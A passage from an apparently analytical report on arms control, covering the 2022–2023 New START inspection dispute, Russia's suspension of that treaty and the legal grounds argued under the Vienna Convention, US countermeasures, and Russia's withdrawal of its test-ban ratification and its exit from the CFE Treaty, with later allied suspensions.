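The two governments were largely arguing about different visas. The Russian ministry's August statement complained about visas for transit countries, while the State Department was referring to visas for the United States, so both could have been right. There is also indirect evidence for the American claim. In June 2023 Washington retaliated by revoking the visas of Russian inspectors and rejecting pending applications for new ones, according to Lee's Associated Press report, *US retaliates for Russia's suspension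 of New START treaty*. Some inspectors must therefore have held valid visas by then. This does not prove that a full team held them in August 2022, and the pending applications show that others were still waiting in June 2023.

Russia said that other countries had closed their airspace. The State Department said that usable routes existed but did not name them. A plane flying from Russia's Far East across the North Pacific can reach Alaska or the American west coast without crossing any third country. This would be a long detour for a team based in Moscow, and the aircraft would need the range or a place to refuel. If the database did not already list such a route, the United States could have added one to its own points of entry with 30 days' notice. Russian planes therefore plausibly had a way in, but the fact sheet does not give enough detail to confirm it.

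The treaty expressly allowed inspectors to travel on commercial flights, although this would have been slower and less private than a government flight. Because normal air service between the two countries had been cut off, inspectors would have had to change planes in a third country, where they might have needed the transit visas that Russia complained about. They would also have had less legal protection, because the treaty made inspection aircraft inviolable but not airliners, and the inspectors' own immunities applied only on the host's territory. Equipment was a smaller problem, because the rules provided for secure storage at the points of entry.

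In its August statement, the ministry did not cite a dated refusal by a named country to let a treaty flight through, which would have been the best evidence for Russia's case. It said only that it had raised the matter with the countries concerned and had received no reply. The lack of a reply was not a refusal, but a pilot still could not have crossed closed airspace without permission.

Whether Russian inspectors could have flown the usual routes over Europe and Canada depends partly on the legal text of the EU, British and Canadian closures. If the rules let a government clear an individual treaty flight, Russia needed permission; otherwise, the inspectors would have needed a detour. Even if the rules allowed exceptions, that would not show whether officials would have granted one in August 2022, six months into Russia's war.

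Russia could have tested whether its inspectors could reach the United States by announcing an inspection there and filing a flight plan. Washington would then have had to approve the plan or openly break the treaty, and any ally that blocked the plane would have given Moscow the proof it lacked. The ministry mentioned no such attempt in its statement.

The two governments could have worked out new travel arrangements in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, but it had last met in October 2021, months before the airspace closures, according to AP's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* (2023). Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian arms control analyst whom DFNC quoted, thought Moscow would want to use the commission to settle how inspections would restart under the new circumstances.

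That would have been a reasonable request. Washington had been unable to agree terms with Moscow for a year, and it then announced an inspection without first holding a commission meeting on the travel problems created by the war. It could have offered to name the routes and obtain written clearance from its allies. If it did so privately, the offer has not helped its case in public.

### How much of the obstacle was real

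The travel restrictions probably made Russian inspections harder but not impossible. A Russian team would have had a more difficult journey than an American one, and the United States could not remove every difficulty by itself, but Russia did not show that its inspectors were unable to make the trip.

The travel problem is much weaker as a reason for what Russia did. It affected Russians travelling to the United States, but the exemption kept Americans out of Russia, where by Moscow's own account they faced no comparable restrictions. Moscow appealed to reciprocity, since it did not want to open its bases while its own inspectors were stuck at home. That is a fair political argument, and a treaty between equals would not last long if only one of them could inspect. But it depends on Russia having been unable to inspect, which it had not proved.

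The COVID-19 argument adds to the doubt, because infection threatened both countries' inspectors, as the ministry acknowledged, and so could not explain a one-sided American advantage. The pandemic was also a less convincing reason to halt inspections in August 2022 than in 2020, though case numbers were still high. In November the commission was finally due to meet and could have taken up the travel dispute, but Russia called off the session and blamed the general state of relations with Washington.

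The evidence suggests that the travel restrictions gave Russia a genuine grievance, which it used as a pretext for a much broader refusal. Stefanovich's comments help explain why Russia lost little by refusing. Both sides had managed without inspections since the spring of 2020, he said, and were fairly satisfied with notifications and satellites. American inspectors would have liked to see two new Russian weapons, the Sarmat and the Avangard. Russia also had reasons to inspect American sites, including a long-running dispute over converted submarine launch tubes, but the new American bomber, submarine and ICBM that it would most want to examine were still to come.

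This judgment could change if the two governments released their correspondence. It would show whether Russia had asked for clearance on a particular route, what the transit countries had been told, and how many inspectors held valid visas on the day of the American notice. Motives are harder to document. Officials in Moscow may have believed the restrictions were unfair and also welcomed an excuse to keep American inspectors out while the United States was arming Ukraine.

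### Inspections as a condition for new talks

Both governments continued to endorse New START while its inspections were halted. At a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 2022, they accepted a draft text committing them to the treaty's "full implementation" and to negotiations on a successor. Russia then blocked the whole document over its wording on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had seized.

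On 31 August Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, said there were "signals" that arms control talks might soon begin. A day later, the US National Security Council said inspections had to resume before the United States would discuss a new treaty, Bugos (2022) reported in *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. The United States had broken off the dialogue because of the invasion. Russia would not let US inspectors return until the two sides had resolved travel problems that came largely from sanctions over the same invasion.

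In its first declaration after the exemption, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads as of 1 September 2022, one below the limit. The United States could no longer check this figure in person. It was 91 higher than a year earlier, which was within the normal fluctuation.

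## Russia's suspension of New START and the end of data exchange, November 2022 to June 2023

Russia's declaration of 1 September 2022 was its last under New START. Over the next nine months, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's commission, announced that it was suspending the treaty, and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States responded by withholding much the same information from Russia. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's central limits.

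### The cancelled meeting in Cairo

The Bilateral Consultative Commission was due to meet in Cairo from 29 November to 6 December 2022, with the restart of inspections as a main topic. Pavel Podvig, an analyst who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, told the US government-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that officials had agreed on the session at working level and that Russia's complaints about visas and flights were "completely resolvable". As far as he knew, the delegates had already packed their bags. He said the matter then reached Russia's senior political leaders, who saw no point in talking to the Americans under the circumstances.

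Moscow told Washington on 28 November that it was postponing a New START meeting due to open the next day, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Delay of Scheduled Meeting on New START Irresponsible* (2022). *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* instead reports four days' notice. Sergey Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, gave technical and political reasons, including the war, and said "this is not a cancellation, but a postponement".

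The treaty's protocol allowed a postponement, but the commission had to meet within 45 days of the requested date of 29 November. Russia let that deadline pass on 13 January 2023 and refused to set another date. The U.S. State Department later said that the agenda had included every topic Russia asked to discuss. By staying away, Russia gave up its best chance to press its complaints about travel and American weapons.

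### The two breaches Washington found

On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress, for the first time, that it could not certify Russia's compliance with New START. Korda (2023), in *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*, called the finding unsurprising. The department had found two breaches:

- Russia had refused American inspections, relying on an exemption that Washington considered invalid.
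- Russia had not convened the commission within the 45 days, and nothing in the treaty excused this for the reasons Russia gave.

The Senate's conditions for ratifying New START also required the government to judge whether a Russian breach threatened US national security. The State Department concluded that these breaches did not, and that there was no "strategic imbalance" between the two countries. It raised a concern about the warhead limit but did not accuse Russia of exceeding it. Russia was still sending data and notifications, so it could have corrected both breaches by admitting inspectors and holding a meeting.

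On 8 February, the Russian Foreign Ministry rejected the findings in its *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023). It repeated that the protocol allowed the exemption from inspections. It also said that any concession on the commission would be "unjustified, untimely and inappropriate" until Washington gave up its hostile policy. This was a political reason for not meeting and did not address the point about the 45 days. The ministry ended by reaffirming Russia's "unwavering commitment" to New START.

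### Putin's announcement

Thirteen days later, on 21 February, Vladimir Putin announced in his state-of-the-nation address that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty, but stressed that it was not withdrawing. The Biden administration had thought that he might announce a complete withdrawal, according to a Guardian report cited in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023). The Arms Control Association reported that Putin said the United States would have to cut off support for Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks before Russia would resume participation.

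Both chambers of the Russian parliament passed the suspension law the next day. Putin signed it on 28 February and it took effect at once, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). Ryabkov said Russia had given the US Embassy formal notice (*Russia keeps door open on future talks about nuclear pact*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 1 March). Russia stopped sending treaty notifications on 28 February.

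Between the speech and the signing, Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, said Washington expected that Russia would not allow or carry out inspections, exchange data, or report the status and location of its weapons. It would still observe the limits and announce its missile launches, she said, according to NTI's *Whither New START*.

Russia had already suspended another arms control treaty, the CFE Treaty, in 2007. Like New START, that treaty gave its members a right to withdraw. Opinio Juris' *Russia "Suspends" Participation in Conventional Forces Treaty* (2007) assessed the CFE suspension under the same general rules of treaty law. Chatham House's *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (2023) notes that the United States never recognised that suspension, but that this made no material difference to what Russia did.

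### Whether Russia had a right to suspend

The Foreign Ministry published its legal case on the day of Putin's speech. It claimed that the United States was in "material breach" of New START and that American hostility amounted to a "fundamental change of circumstances". Both phrases come from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that sets out when a state may stop carrying out a treaty. On 8 February the ministry had complained about largely the same American conduct without calling it a material breach.

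Russia is a party to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, although much of it restates customary law that binds states anyway. Under the convention, a state cannot use its own domestic law to justify breaking a treaty, so the Russian parliament's vote did not release Russia from New START, and Russia needed one of the convention's grounds for suspension.

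#### Article 57: permission or consent

Article 57 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows suspension when the treaty provides for it or when all the parties consent. *Sealing Pandora's Box* (Johnson 2025) points out that Article XIV of New START contains a right to withdraw but no right to suspend. The United States did not consent to a suspension. Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, who had helped negotiate New START for the United States, therefore concluded that the treaty did not permit Russia's suspension. *Has New START Reached a Dead End?* (Parsie 2024) endorses their argument.

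New START has no suspension clause, which rules out Article 57. But Articles 60 and 62 allow suspension on other grounds even without such a clause, so Washington also had to show that neither applied.

#### Article 60: material breach

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend the treaty "in whole or in part". A breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose, or unlawfully repudiates the whole treaty. This was Russia's most promising legal ground for suspension, and it would have allowed Russia to suspend the checks while leaving the limits in force.

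Russia's main charge was that the United States had removed more than 100 weapons from the count without properly converting or eliminating them. According to Bugos, the dispute concerned 56 launchers for Trident submarine missiles and 41 B-52H bombers, 97 in total. The rest were presumably weapons that Russia said Washington had merely renamed so that the treaty no longer covered them.

The charge was serious because counting the 97 disputed launchers and bombers would have put the United States over a central limit. On 1 March 2023 the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the number allowed, and the disputed items would have raised the total to 897. The effect on the other two limits would have been much smaller. The disputed launchers held no missiles, so only the bombers could have raised the number of deployed missiles and bombers, from 662 to at most 703 against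 a limit of 700. Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, so the warhead total would have risen from 1,419 to at most 1,460, still under the limit of 1,550.

The two governments disagreed about whether the U.S. conversions of launchers and bombers were valid. The Russian Foreign Ministry said Washington had declared weapons converted without letting Russia reliably verify the work. The U.S. State Department replied that the converted launchers and bombers could no longer use nuclear weapons, that it had exhibited them to Russia as the treaty required, and that Russian inspectors were free to examine them. It also said the two sides had reached an understanding on extra, voluntary measures for the submarine launchers, and that Russia had publicly acknowledged this effort. It mentioned no such understanding about the bombers.

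The American position is stronger on the public evidence. Russia had no right to veto the conversions, and its claim that it could not verify them is hard to sustain because it had not announced an inspection in the United States since 25 February 2020. Russia would answer that the pandemic and then the travel restrictions had kept its inspectors at home. Its worry that the United States could reverse the conversions may well have been sincere, but a conversion that satisfies the treaty is not a breach just because Russia would have preferred a more permanent one.

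Russia also faced a problem of timing. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state can no longer rely on a breach if it knew the facts and then expressly agreed that the treaty "continues in operation". Russia knew about the American conversions when it agreed in 2021 to extend New START for five years, and it reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty less than two weeks before suspending it. Russia could reply that it had protested for years and extended the treaty without dropping its complaint. The protests would help show that it had not silently accepted the conversions, but they would not cancel its express agreement to continue the treaty.

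The ministry made other complaints that were even harder to present as breaches of New START. It accused the United States of helping Ukraine attack Russian bases covered by the treaty. According to Exchange Monitor, news organisations reported in December 2022 that Ukrainian drones had struck the bomber base at Engels, some 450 miles southeast of Moscow, though Ukraine did not claim responsibility. Russia argued that American inspectors might gather intelligence for further strikes.

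A government at war could reasonably worry about this. Washington answered that the treaty gave host countries the means to protect the facilities that inspectors visited. Even if Washington was too optimistic, the danger at Engels might have justified keeping inspectors away from there for a time, but it did not justify withholding data about Russia's submarines.

Russia also complained about American missile defences. New START's preamble recognised a link between offensive and defensive weapons, and Russia had declared at signing and ratification that the treaty could survive only if the United States did not expand its defences. That declaration was unilateral, so it was evidence of what might lead Russia to leave the treaty but did not prove that the United States had broken a promise.

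#### Article 62: a fundamental change of circumstances

Russia's second ground was that relations had changed too much for the treaty to continue. The ministry said Russia would never have signed without the principles of mutual trust and cooperation in the preamble, and that the United States was now openly seeking Russia's "strategic defeat". *Why Russia Is Treating Arms Control Treaties as Bargaining Chips* (Ryan, 2024) reports that Konstantin Kosachev, a Russian senator, told the upper chamber that this intention met the requirements of Article 62.

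Article 62 allows a state to invoke a change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms "the extent of obligations still to be performed". A state also cannot invoke a change that results from its own breach of an obligation to another party to the treaty.

The ministry made its claim about the preamble to try to meet the condition about consent. The claim has some merit, because the negotiators chose to mention trust in the preamble. But states negotiate arms control with rivals, and New START's withdrawal clause provided for extraordinary events. The negotiators had therefore foreseen that relations might become very bad, even if they had not foreseen this war.

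The condition about obligations is even harder for Russia to meet. Gottemoeller and Brown argued that American aid to Ukraine did not transform what the treaty required. Although hosting American inspectors had become more unpleasant for Moscow, and perhaps riskier, Russia had to keep to the same ceilings, send the same data and accept the same eighteen inspections a year as in 2011.

Ryan also objects that Russia caused the change itself. By invading Ukraine, Russia violated the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force, and other states could lawfully help Ukraine defend itself. Russia owes the duty not to use force to all UN members, including the United States, so it could not use the resulting hostility to escape New START. Russia rejects this description of the invasion, but even if that question is left open, Russia's argument fails on the condition about obligations.

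No court has ruled on the suspension. Articles 57 and 62 give Russia little support, and Article 60 would help only if Russia could prove a serious American violation, which it did not do in public. The United States was therefore probably right that the suspension was invalid and that Russia still had to carry out the treaty.

Even a valid suspension could have left New START formally in force for years without any working checks. Caroline Zisette points out in *Treaties in Limbo*, published in the Fordham International Law Journal, that the Vienna Convention sets no maximum length for a suspension and is unclear about how far a suspension may go in disabling a treaty's central mechanisms.

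### The American response

In mid-March, the United States said that the suspension was "legally invalid" and that Russia was still violating the treaty. It then began withholding information as well. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four measures.

| Date | What the United States stopped | What Russia had already done |
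|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | Its twice-yearly data update | Confirmed that it would not send its own |
| 1 June 2023 | Notifications, including changes in the status and location of missiles and launchers | Stopped its own on 28 February |
| 1 June 2023 | Help for Russian inspections: it revoked inspectors' and aircrews' visas, refused pending applications and cancelled standing flight clearances | Refused American inspections since August 2022 |
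| 1 June 2023 | Telemetry from missile test flights | Refused to meet in the commission, which had to agree the number of flights |

The missing data update was the biggest single loss of information. The United States withheld its base-by-base figures and identifiers from Russia in March, but on 15 May it published its totals for the treaty's three central limits. That gave Moscow a small part of what the full exchange would have provided. The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces reported that Washington left the Russian column blank except for a note that Russia had provided nothing.

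The United States continued sending notifications after it stopped sharing data. From 28 February to 1 June, it told Russia about changes in its forces while Russia sent no equivalent messages. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, defended ending the notifications by saying that Russia should not receive benefits from a treaty it refused to obey.

The other measures had less practical effect. Russia had not tried to send inspectors to the United States for more than three years, so cancelling their visas did not stop any planned visit, but it meant that a Russian team could no longer come at short notice if Russia changed its mind. The State Department noted that the treaty required the two sides to exchange telemetry only on an agreed number of launches. Without an agreement, the United States had no duty to provide any.

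### Why Washington did not suspend the treaty

The United States called its response "countermeasures". In international law, a countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's breach. It must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and intended to bring the other state back into compliance. The State Department said it had told Russia about each measure in advance and had offered to reverse them all if Russia resumed its part of the treaty.

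This label fitted Washington's claim that New START was still fully binding. A senior official said the United States could take such steps "without actually suspending the treaty ourselves", according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*. Suspension releases the parties from their obligations to each other while it lasts. Suspending the whole treaty would therefore have weakened Washington's argument that Russia was legally bound to obey the limits and readmit inspectors.

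The United States could probably have made a better case for suspension than Russia did. Inspections were central to checking the warhead limit, so Russia's blanket refusal to allow them was plausibly a material breach under Article 60. That article would also have let the United States suspend only the data exchange and notifications. But if both governments had invoked suspension, the United States would have found it harder to explain to other countries how its position differed from Russia's.

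The United States could defend withholding the information whether or not Russia's suspension was valid. If it was valid, the United States no longer had to send Russia data either. If it was invalid, Russia was in breach and Washington could withhold data as a countermeasure. Calling the suspension invalid mattered mostly for the treaty's limits, which Washington wanted to keep legally binding on both sides.

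The United States could also have withdrawn. Gottemoeller and Brown argued against this, saying that Russia's suspension did not jeopardise US supreme interests, the treaty's test for withdrawal. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American defence research institute, found their view "curious". It recalled that in 2010 the Obama administration had urged the Senate to approve New START promptly because going without inspections was dangerous, yet the treaty's defenders now seemed to find the loss of inspections tolerable.

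This is a fair criticism of how the treaty's supporters argued in 2010. It is a weaker argument for leaving in 2023, because leaving would not have brought the inspectors back and would have released Russia from the limits as well.

The countermeasures did not achieve their stated purpose, since Russia did not resume the data exchange or the inspections. Russia had made its return to the treaty conditional on American policy toward Ukraine, and the United States had said in March that the suspension would not reduce its support for Ukraine. Losing American data was a small penalty compared with what Russia wanted from the war. According to Parsie, the State Department found that by the end of 2023 Russia was violating five treaty provisions, which covered inspections, commission meetings, notifications, data updates and the yearly discussion of telemetry.

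### The limits and the launch notices

Both governments kept to the central limits but gave different reasons. The United States said the treaty still obliged each side to observe them. Russia described its restraint as a "responsible approach" that would preserve predictability, and promised to continue it for the life of the treaty. Russia could therefore present the limits as its own choice while expecting the United States to keep to them.

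Even on Moscow's theory, Russia was not entirely free to build up its forces. Article 72 of the Vienna Convention bars states from acts that would obstruct a suspended treaty's return to operation. MP-IDSA's *Implications of the New START Suspension*, from an Indian defence institute, suggests that this rule was guiding Russia. A large increase in deployed warheads would have made the treaty much harder to restart, and Russia said in February that it wanted to keep open the possibility of restarting it.

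The two countries also continued to warn each other of missile launches. New START required such warnings, but so did the Ballistic Missile Launch Notifications Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1988. Under it, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice before launching an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile, and states the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area. The messages go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Russia's suspension law did not affect the 1988 agreement, and both governments said they would keep applying it.

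The United States also continued to announce major strategic exercises under a separate 1989 agreement. Launch notices give the time of a missile launch and where the missile will land, which reduces the danger that one side will mistake a test for an attack. They reveal almost nothing about how many weapons a country has deployed, and they don't disclose how many warheads are on the missiles still in silos.

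## Russia withdraws its test-ban ratification and leaves the CFE Treaty, 2023

By the summer of 2023 Russia had stopped New START's checks but was still a party to the treaty. On 3 November it withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), and on 7 November it left the CFE Treaty, which limited conventional weapons in Europe. In both cases, unlike with New START, it gave up formal commitments but changed very little in practice.

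The two withdrawals probably fell in the same week by chance. Russia had given notice on the CFE Treaty on 9 June, and the 150-day notice period set the date of its departure. Russia's parliament did not vote on the test-ban bill until October.

### Why the test ban is not in force

The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996. By its thirtieth anniversary, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It has still not taken effect, because all 44 states named in its text, which have nuclear weapons or the means to develop them, must ratify it first.

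Before November 2023, eight of the 44 states that must ratify the test-ban treaty for it to enter into force had not done so. India, Pakistan and North Korea had never signed it, while the United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran had signed but not ratified it. Russia's withdrawal of its ratification raised the number to nine.

Until the test-ban treaty enters into force, no member can demand an on-site inspection of a suspected test. The monitoring stations already operate, under a Preparatory Commission in Vienna that the signatories set up.

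### The withdrawal of ratification

On 5 October 2023, Vladimir Putin told the Valdai Discussion Club, a yearly conference in Sochi, that he was not ready to say whether Russia needed to test nuclear weapons again. He complained that the United States had signed the CTBT in 1996 but never ratified it, while Russia had ratified it in 2000, and he suggested a "tit-for-tat response". The Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a bill to withdraw the ratification by 415 votes to 0 in mid-October, and the upper house passed it by 156 to 0 on 25 October (Kuramitsu, 2023, *Russia 'Deratifies' Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). Putin signed the law on 2 November.

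In a letter to the UN Secretary-General dated the same day, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov withdrew the ratification and confirmed that Russia would remain a signatory and keep taking part in the Preparatory Commission. The notice circulated by the UN, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2023), gives 3 November as the effective date. No state had withdrawn a CTBT ratification before.

Lavrov's letter does not mention Russia's moratorium on nuclear testing, but other officials promised to maintain it. Vladimir Yermakov, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said in October that Russia did not intend to resume tests, and recalled Putin's statement in February that Russia would test only if the United States did so first. Russia also said it would keep operating the monitoring stations on its territory and sharing their data.

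Withdrawing ratification changed little legally, because the CTBT had never entered into force and so had not fully bound any state. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat its object and purpose unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. Russia kept its signature, so it could still be held to that duty, and a nuclear test explosion would be hard to reconcile with it.

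Russia's argument about parity was accurate in that, after 3 November, Russia and the United States had the same formal status, as signatories that had not ratified. But the imbalance had existed since 2000, so parity alone does not explain why Russia corrected it in the second year of a war in which the United States was arming Ukraine. The withdrawal also set back the test-ban treaty's entry into force, but only slightly, because eight other governments were already holding it up.

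The moratorium depends on what the United States does, which became less certain on 30 October 2025, when President Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume testing. American officials disagreed about whether he meant nuclear explosions or the experiments without a chain reaction that the country already conducts. Putin repeated that Russia would match a full test, and his government ordered preparations at the Novaya Zemlya test site as a precaution. By September 2026 the White House had still not clarified its position, according to Kommersant.

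### What the CFE Treaty limited

NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. It set equal ceilings for the two blocs on five kinds of equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals, all of which an army would need for a surprise attack or a large offensive. The Soviet Union had many more of these weapons, so it had to make the deepest cuts.

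The Soviet Union's successor states divided its share among themselves at Tashkent in 1992. *Zelenski suspendă prevederile tratatului internațional din 1996 care limita numărul de tancuri*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, gives the resulting figures for Russia and Ukraine.

| Equipment | Ceiling for each bloc | Russia's share | Ukraine's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 6,400 | 4,080 |
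| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 11,480 | 5,050 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 6,415 | 4,040 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 3,450 | 1,090 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 890 | 330 |

Each bloc also had to keep some of its ground equipment in storage. For example, it could have no more than 16,500 tanks in active units. Separate limits applied on the northern and southern flanks to prevent concentrations of forces there. A 1996 agreement, the Flank Document, redrew the flank areas and relaxed the limits for Russia and Ukraine.

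To verify compliance, the members exchanged data every December, notified one another of changes, and inspected one another's units and the destruction of surplus weapons. They carried out more than 4,000 on-site inspections. The treaty eventually led to the destruction of over 72,000 pieces of equipment, according to Giveh and Kimball (2023), in *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty*. Its members settled disputes in the Joint Consultative Group in Vienna, which had roughly the same role as the Bilateral Consultative Commission under New START.

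Russia's quotas were generous enough that the build-up of early 2022 might not have exceeded them. Ukraine counted less than half as many Russian tanks and armoured combat vehicles near its border and in Crimea as Russia could have held in its whole European zone. Russia also had other forces in that zone, and the flank limits might have restricted some of the build-up. But the data and inspections would probably have been more useful to Ukraine in February 2022 than the ceilings.

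### The suspension of 2007

Russia had stopped supplying that data long before. The dispute began because the treaty set ceilings for two blocs, which made little sense once Warsaw Pact members started joining NATO. At Istanbul in 1999, the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the bloc ceilings with national ones. Russia ratified it, but the NATO countries refused to because Russia still had troops in Georgia and Moldova that it had promised at Istanbul to withdraw. Russia called this a pretext and complained that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had joined NATO without being subject to any CFE limits.

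On 14 July 2007, Russia announced that it would suspend the original CFE Treaty from 12 December. The suspension covered both the treaty's limits and their verification. Russia had reportedly begun turning inspectors away in June, so on its side the limits formally outlasted verification, but only by a few months.

Several governments objected that the treaty contained no right to suspend. Russia replied in July 2008 that a state entitled to leave a treaty permanently must also be entitled to suspend it temporarily, citing the legal maxim that the greater includes the lesser. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* includes both the objections and Russia's reply. The Netherlands keeps this record as the treaty's depositary, the government that receives the parties' formal notices.

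The maxim's comparison is flawed because a state that withdraws from a treaty loses its rights as well as its duties. When Russia suspended the CFE Treaty, it kept its seat in the Joint Consultative Group while claiming that the treaty's ceilings no longer applied to it, and NATO members continued to send Russia their data for four years.

On 22 November 2011, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands each announced that they would stop giving Russia annual data and notifications under the CFE Treaty, and stop accepting its inspections, for as long as Russia failed to perform its own obligations. Moldova followed in December. The United States and the United Kingdom added in their notes that they would still observe the treaty's numerical limits toward the other members.

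Washington responded in much the same way over New START in 2023, and Russia did not come back either time. The response also shows a practical reason why checks are easier to stop than limits in a treaty with many members. The United States could send its data to 28 countries but not to Russia, whereas it could not have one number of tanks for Russia and another for Poland.

Russia stopped attending the CFE Treaty's Joint Consultative Group in March 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea. When the full-scale war began in February 2022, Russia had already been outside the treaty's data exchange and inspections for more than fourteen years, so the war did not cause it to leave them.

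### Russia's departure

On 10 May 2023, Putin signed a decree to begin leaving the CFE Treaty, and parliament approved the exit later that month. The Moscow Times reported that the Kremlin called Putin's signature on the law a formality because the treaty was "already dead".

Russia claimed in its notice of 9 June that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, which is the treaty's condition for withdrawal. It complained that NATO's taking in new members without any change to the treaty's two groups of states had let the alliance get around the group ceilings. It also complained that the allies had never ratified the adapted treaty, and it objected to transfers of conventional weapons without mentioning Ukraine. Russia called Finland's accession to NATO that spring "the last straw".

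The complaint about the two groups had substance. Poland and Hungary, for example, still counted toward the eastern ceilings although both had joined NATO in 1999. But Russia had not observed the treaty since 2007. Finland was not a party, and Russia could send more tanks to the Finnish border without withdrawing because it already considered itself free of the ceilings. Giveh and Kimball expected the withdrawal to have no effect on Russia's military posture.

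### The allied suspensions

NATO responded on the day Russia left, calling it "unsustainable" for its members to keep to the treaty while Russia did not. It said they intended to suspend the treaty "for as long as necessary". Of the 31 allies, 22 were parties. Reports at the time gave 7 December as the common date for suspension, but each country had to send its own notice, and the dates spread over almost a year.

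| Suspension took effect | NATO members |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bulgaria (7 November) |
| December 2023 | France, Italy, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States (7 December); Romania (14 December) |
| February 2024 | Belgium and Canada (7 February); Norway; Portugal (29 February) |
| April 2024 | Germany and Türkiye (8 April); Denmark; Iceland |
| Later in 2024 | Poland (23 May); Hungary; Spain |
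| No date in the notice | Czech Republic, Greece, Luxembourg and Slovakia, which all wrote in November or December 2023 |

Jake Sullivan said that suspending the CFE Treaty would free the allies from restrictions on "planning, deployments, and exercises" that no longer bound Russia (Sullivan (2023), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*). The ceilings on Western forces had stayed in place for sixteen years after Russia suspended its participation, and ended only when it formally left. American officials added that individual countries could keep exchanging data voluntarily, and several announced which provisions they would still observe.

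Most of the allies that gave a legal ground cited a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which Russia had invoked in February to suspend New START. The allies had a better case than Russia. Russia had invaded another CFE party with the kinds of weapons the treaty limited, and it no longer had any obligations under the treaty, even though its forces had been the main reason for the ceilings.

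The allies had a stronger argument in Russia's invasion of Ukraine than in its withdrawal from the treaty. The treaty expressly allowed withdrawal, as the United States acknowledged in its notice, so the parties must have foreseen that one of them might leave. The allies had also lived with Russia's non-performance since 2007, which makes it harder to argue that its departure in 2023 transformed their obligations.

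On 15 November, Iulia Zhdanova, a Russian delegate in Vienna, accused the allies of hypocrisy. She argued that by suspending the treaty themselves, they were "indirectly acknowledging the rightfulness" of Russia's suspension in 2007 (Zhdanova (2023), in *On the reaction of Western States to Russia’s withdrawal from the Treaty*). The charge is fair against governments such as Türkiye's, which had objected in 2008 mainly that the treaty had no suspension clause. It does not apply to the United States and Canada, which had also said that Russia had no grounds under general treaty law. Zhdanova also complained that the allies were skipping the procedure Russia had followed, but Denmark and Germany had already given the same 150 days' notice.

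### Ukraine and the remaining parties

States outside NATO also suspended the CFE Treaty. Belarus did so toward Poland and the Czech Republic in October 2023 and toward all parties in June 2024. Georgia and Moldova also suspended it, and Kazakhstan followed in December 2025.

Ukraine has taken much longer than most to suspend the treaty. In July 2025, its foreign ministry said it had "initiated the suspension" of its obligations, which TASS's *Ukraine suspends its commitments under Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe* wrongly reported as a completed step. In late September 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky issued a decree suspending the Flank Document, which among other things had limited Ukraine to 400 tanks in the Odesa region. On 3 October 2026, Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha said the government was still seeking a law to suspend the treaty itself, according to Ukrinform.

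In August 2026, the depositary's record contained no notice from Ukraine. Of the 29 states that remained parties after Russia left, only Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine had not suspended the treaty. Ukraine was therefore still formally subject to a cap on its tanks nearly three years after Russia's exit.

### Signals to the West and Russia's own account

Western governments and analysts mostly saw the two withdrawals as political messages. In *Russia's Planned Withdrawal of Its CTBT Ratification*, Blinken (2023) linked the test-ban decision to an effort to "heighten nuclear risks and raise tensions" during the war. In *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*, Rosa Hernández (2023) called the CFE withdrawal "another symbolic blow" to European security.

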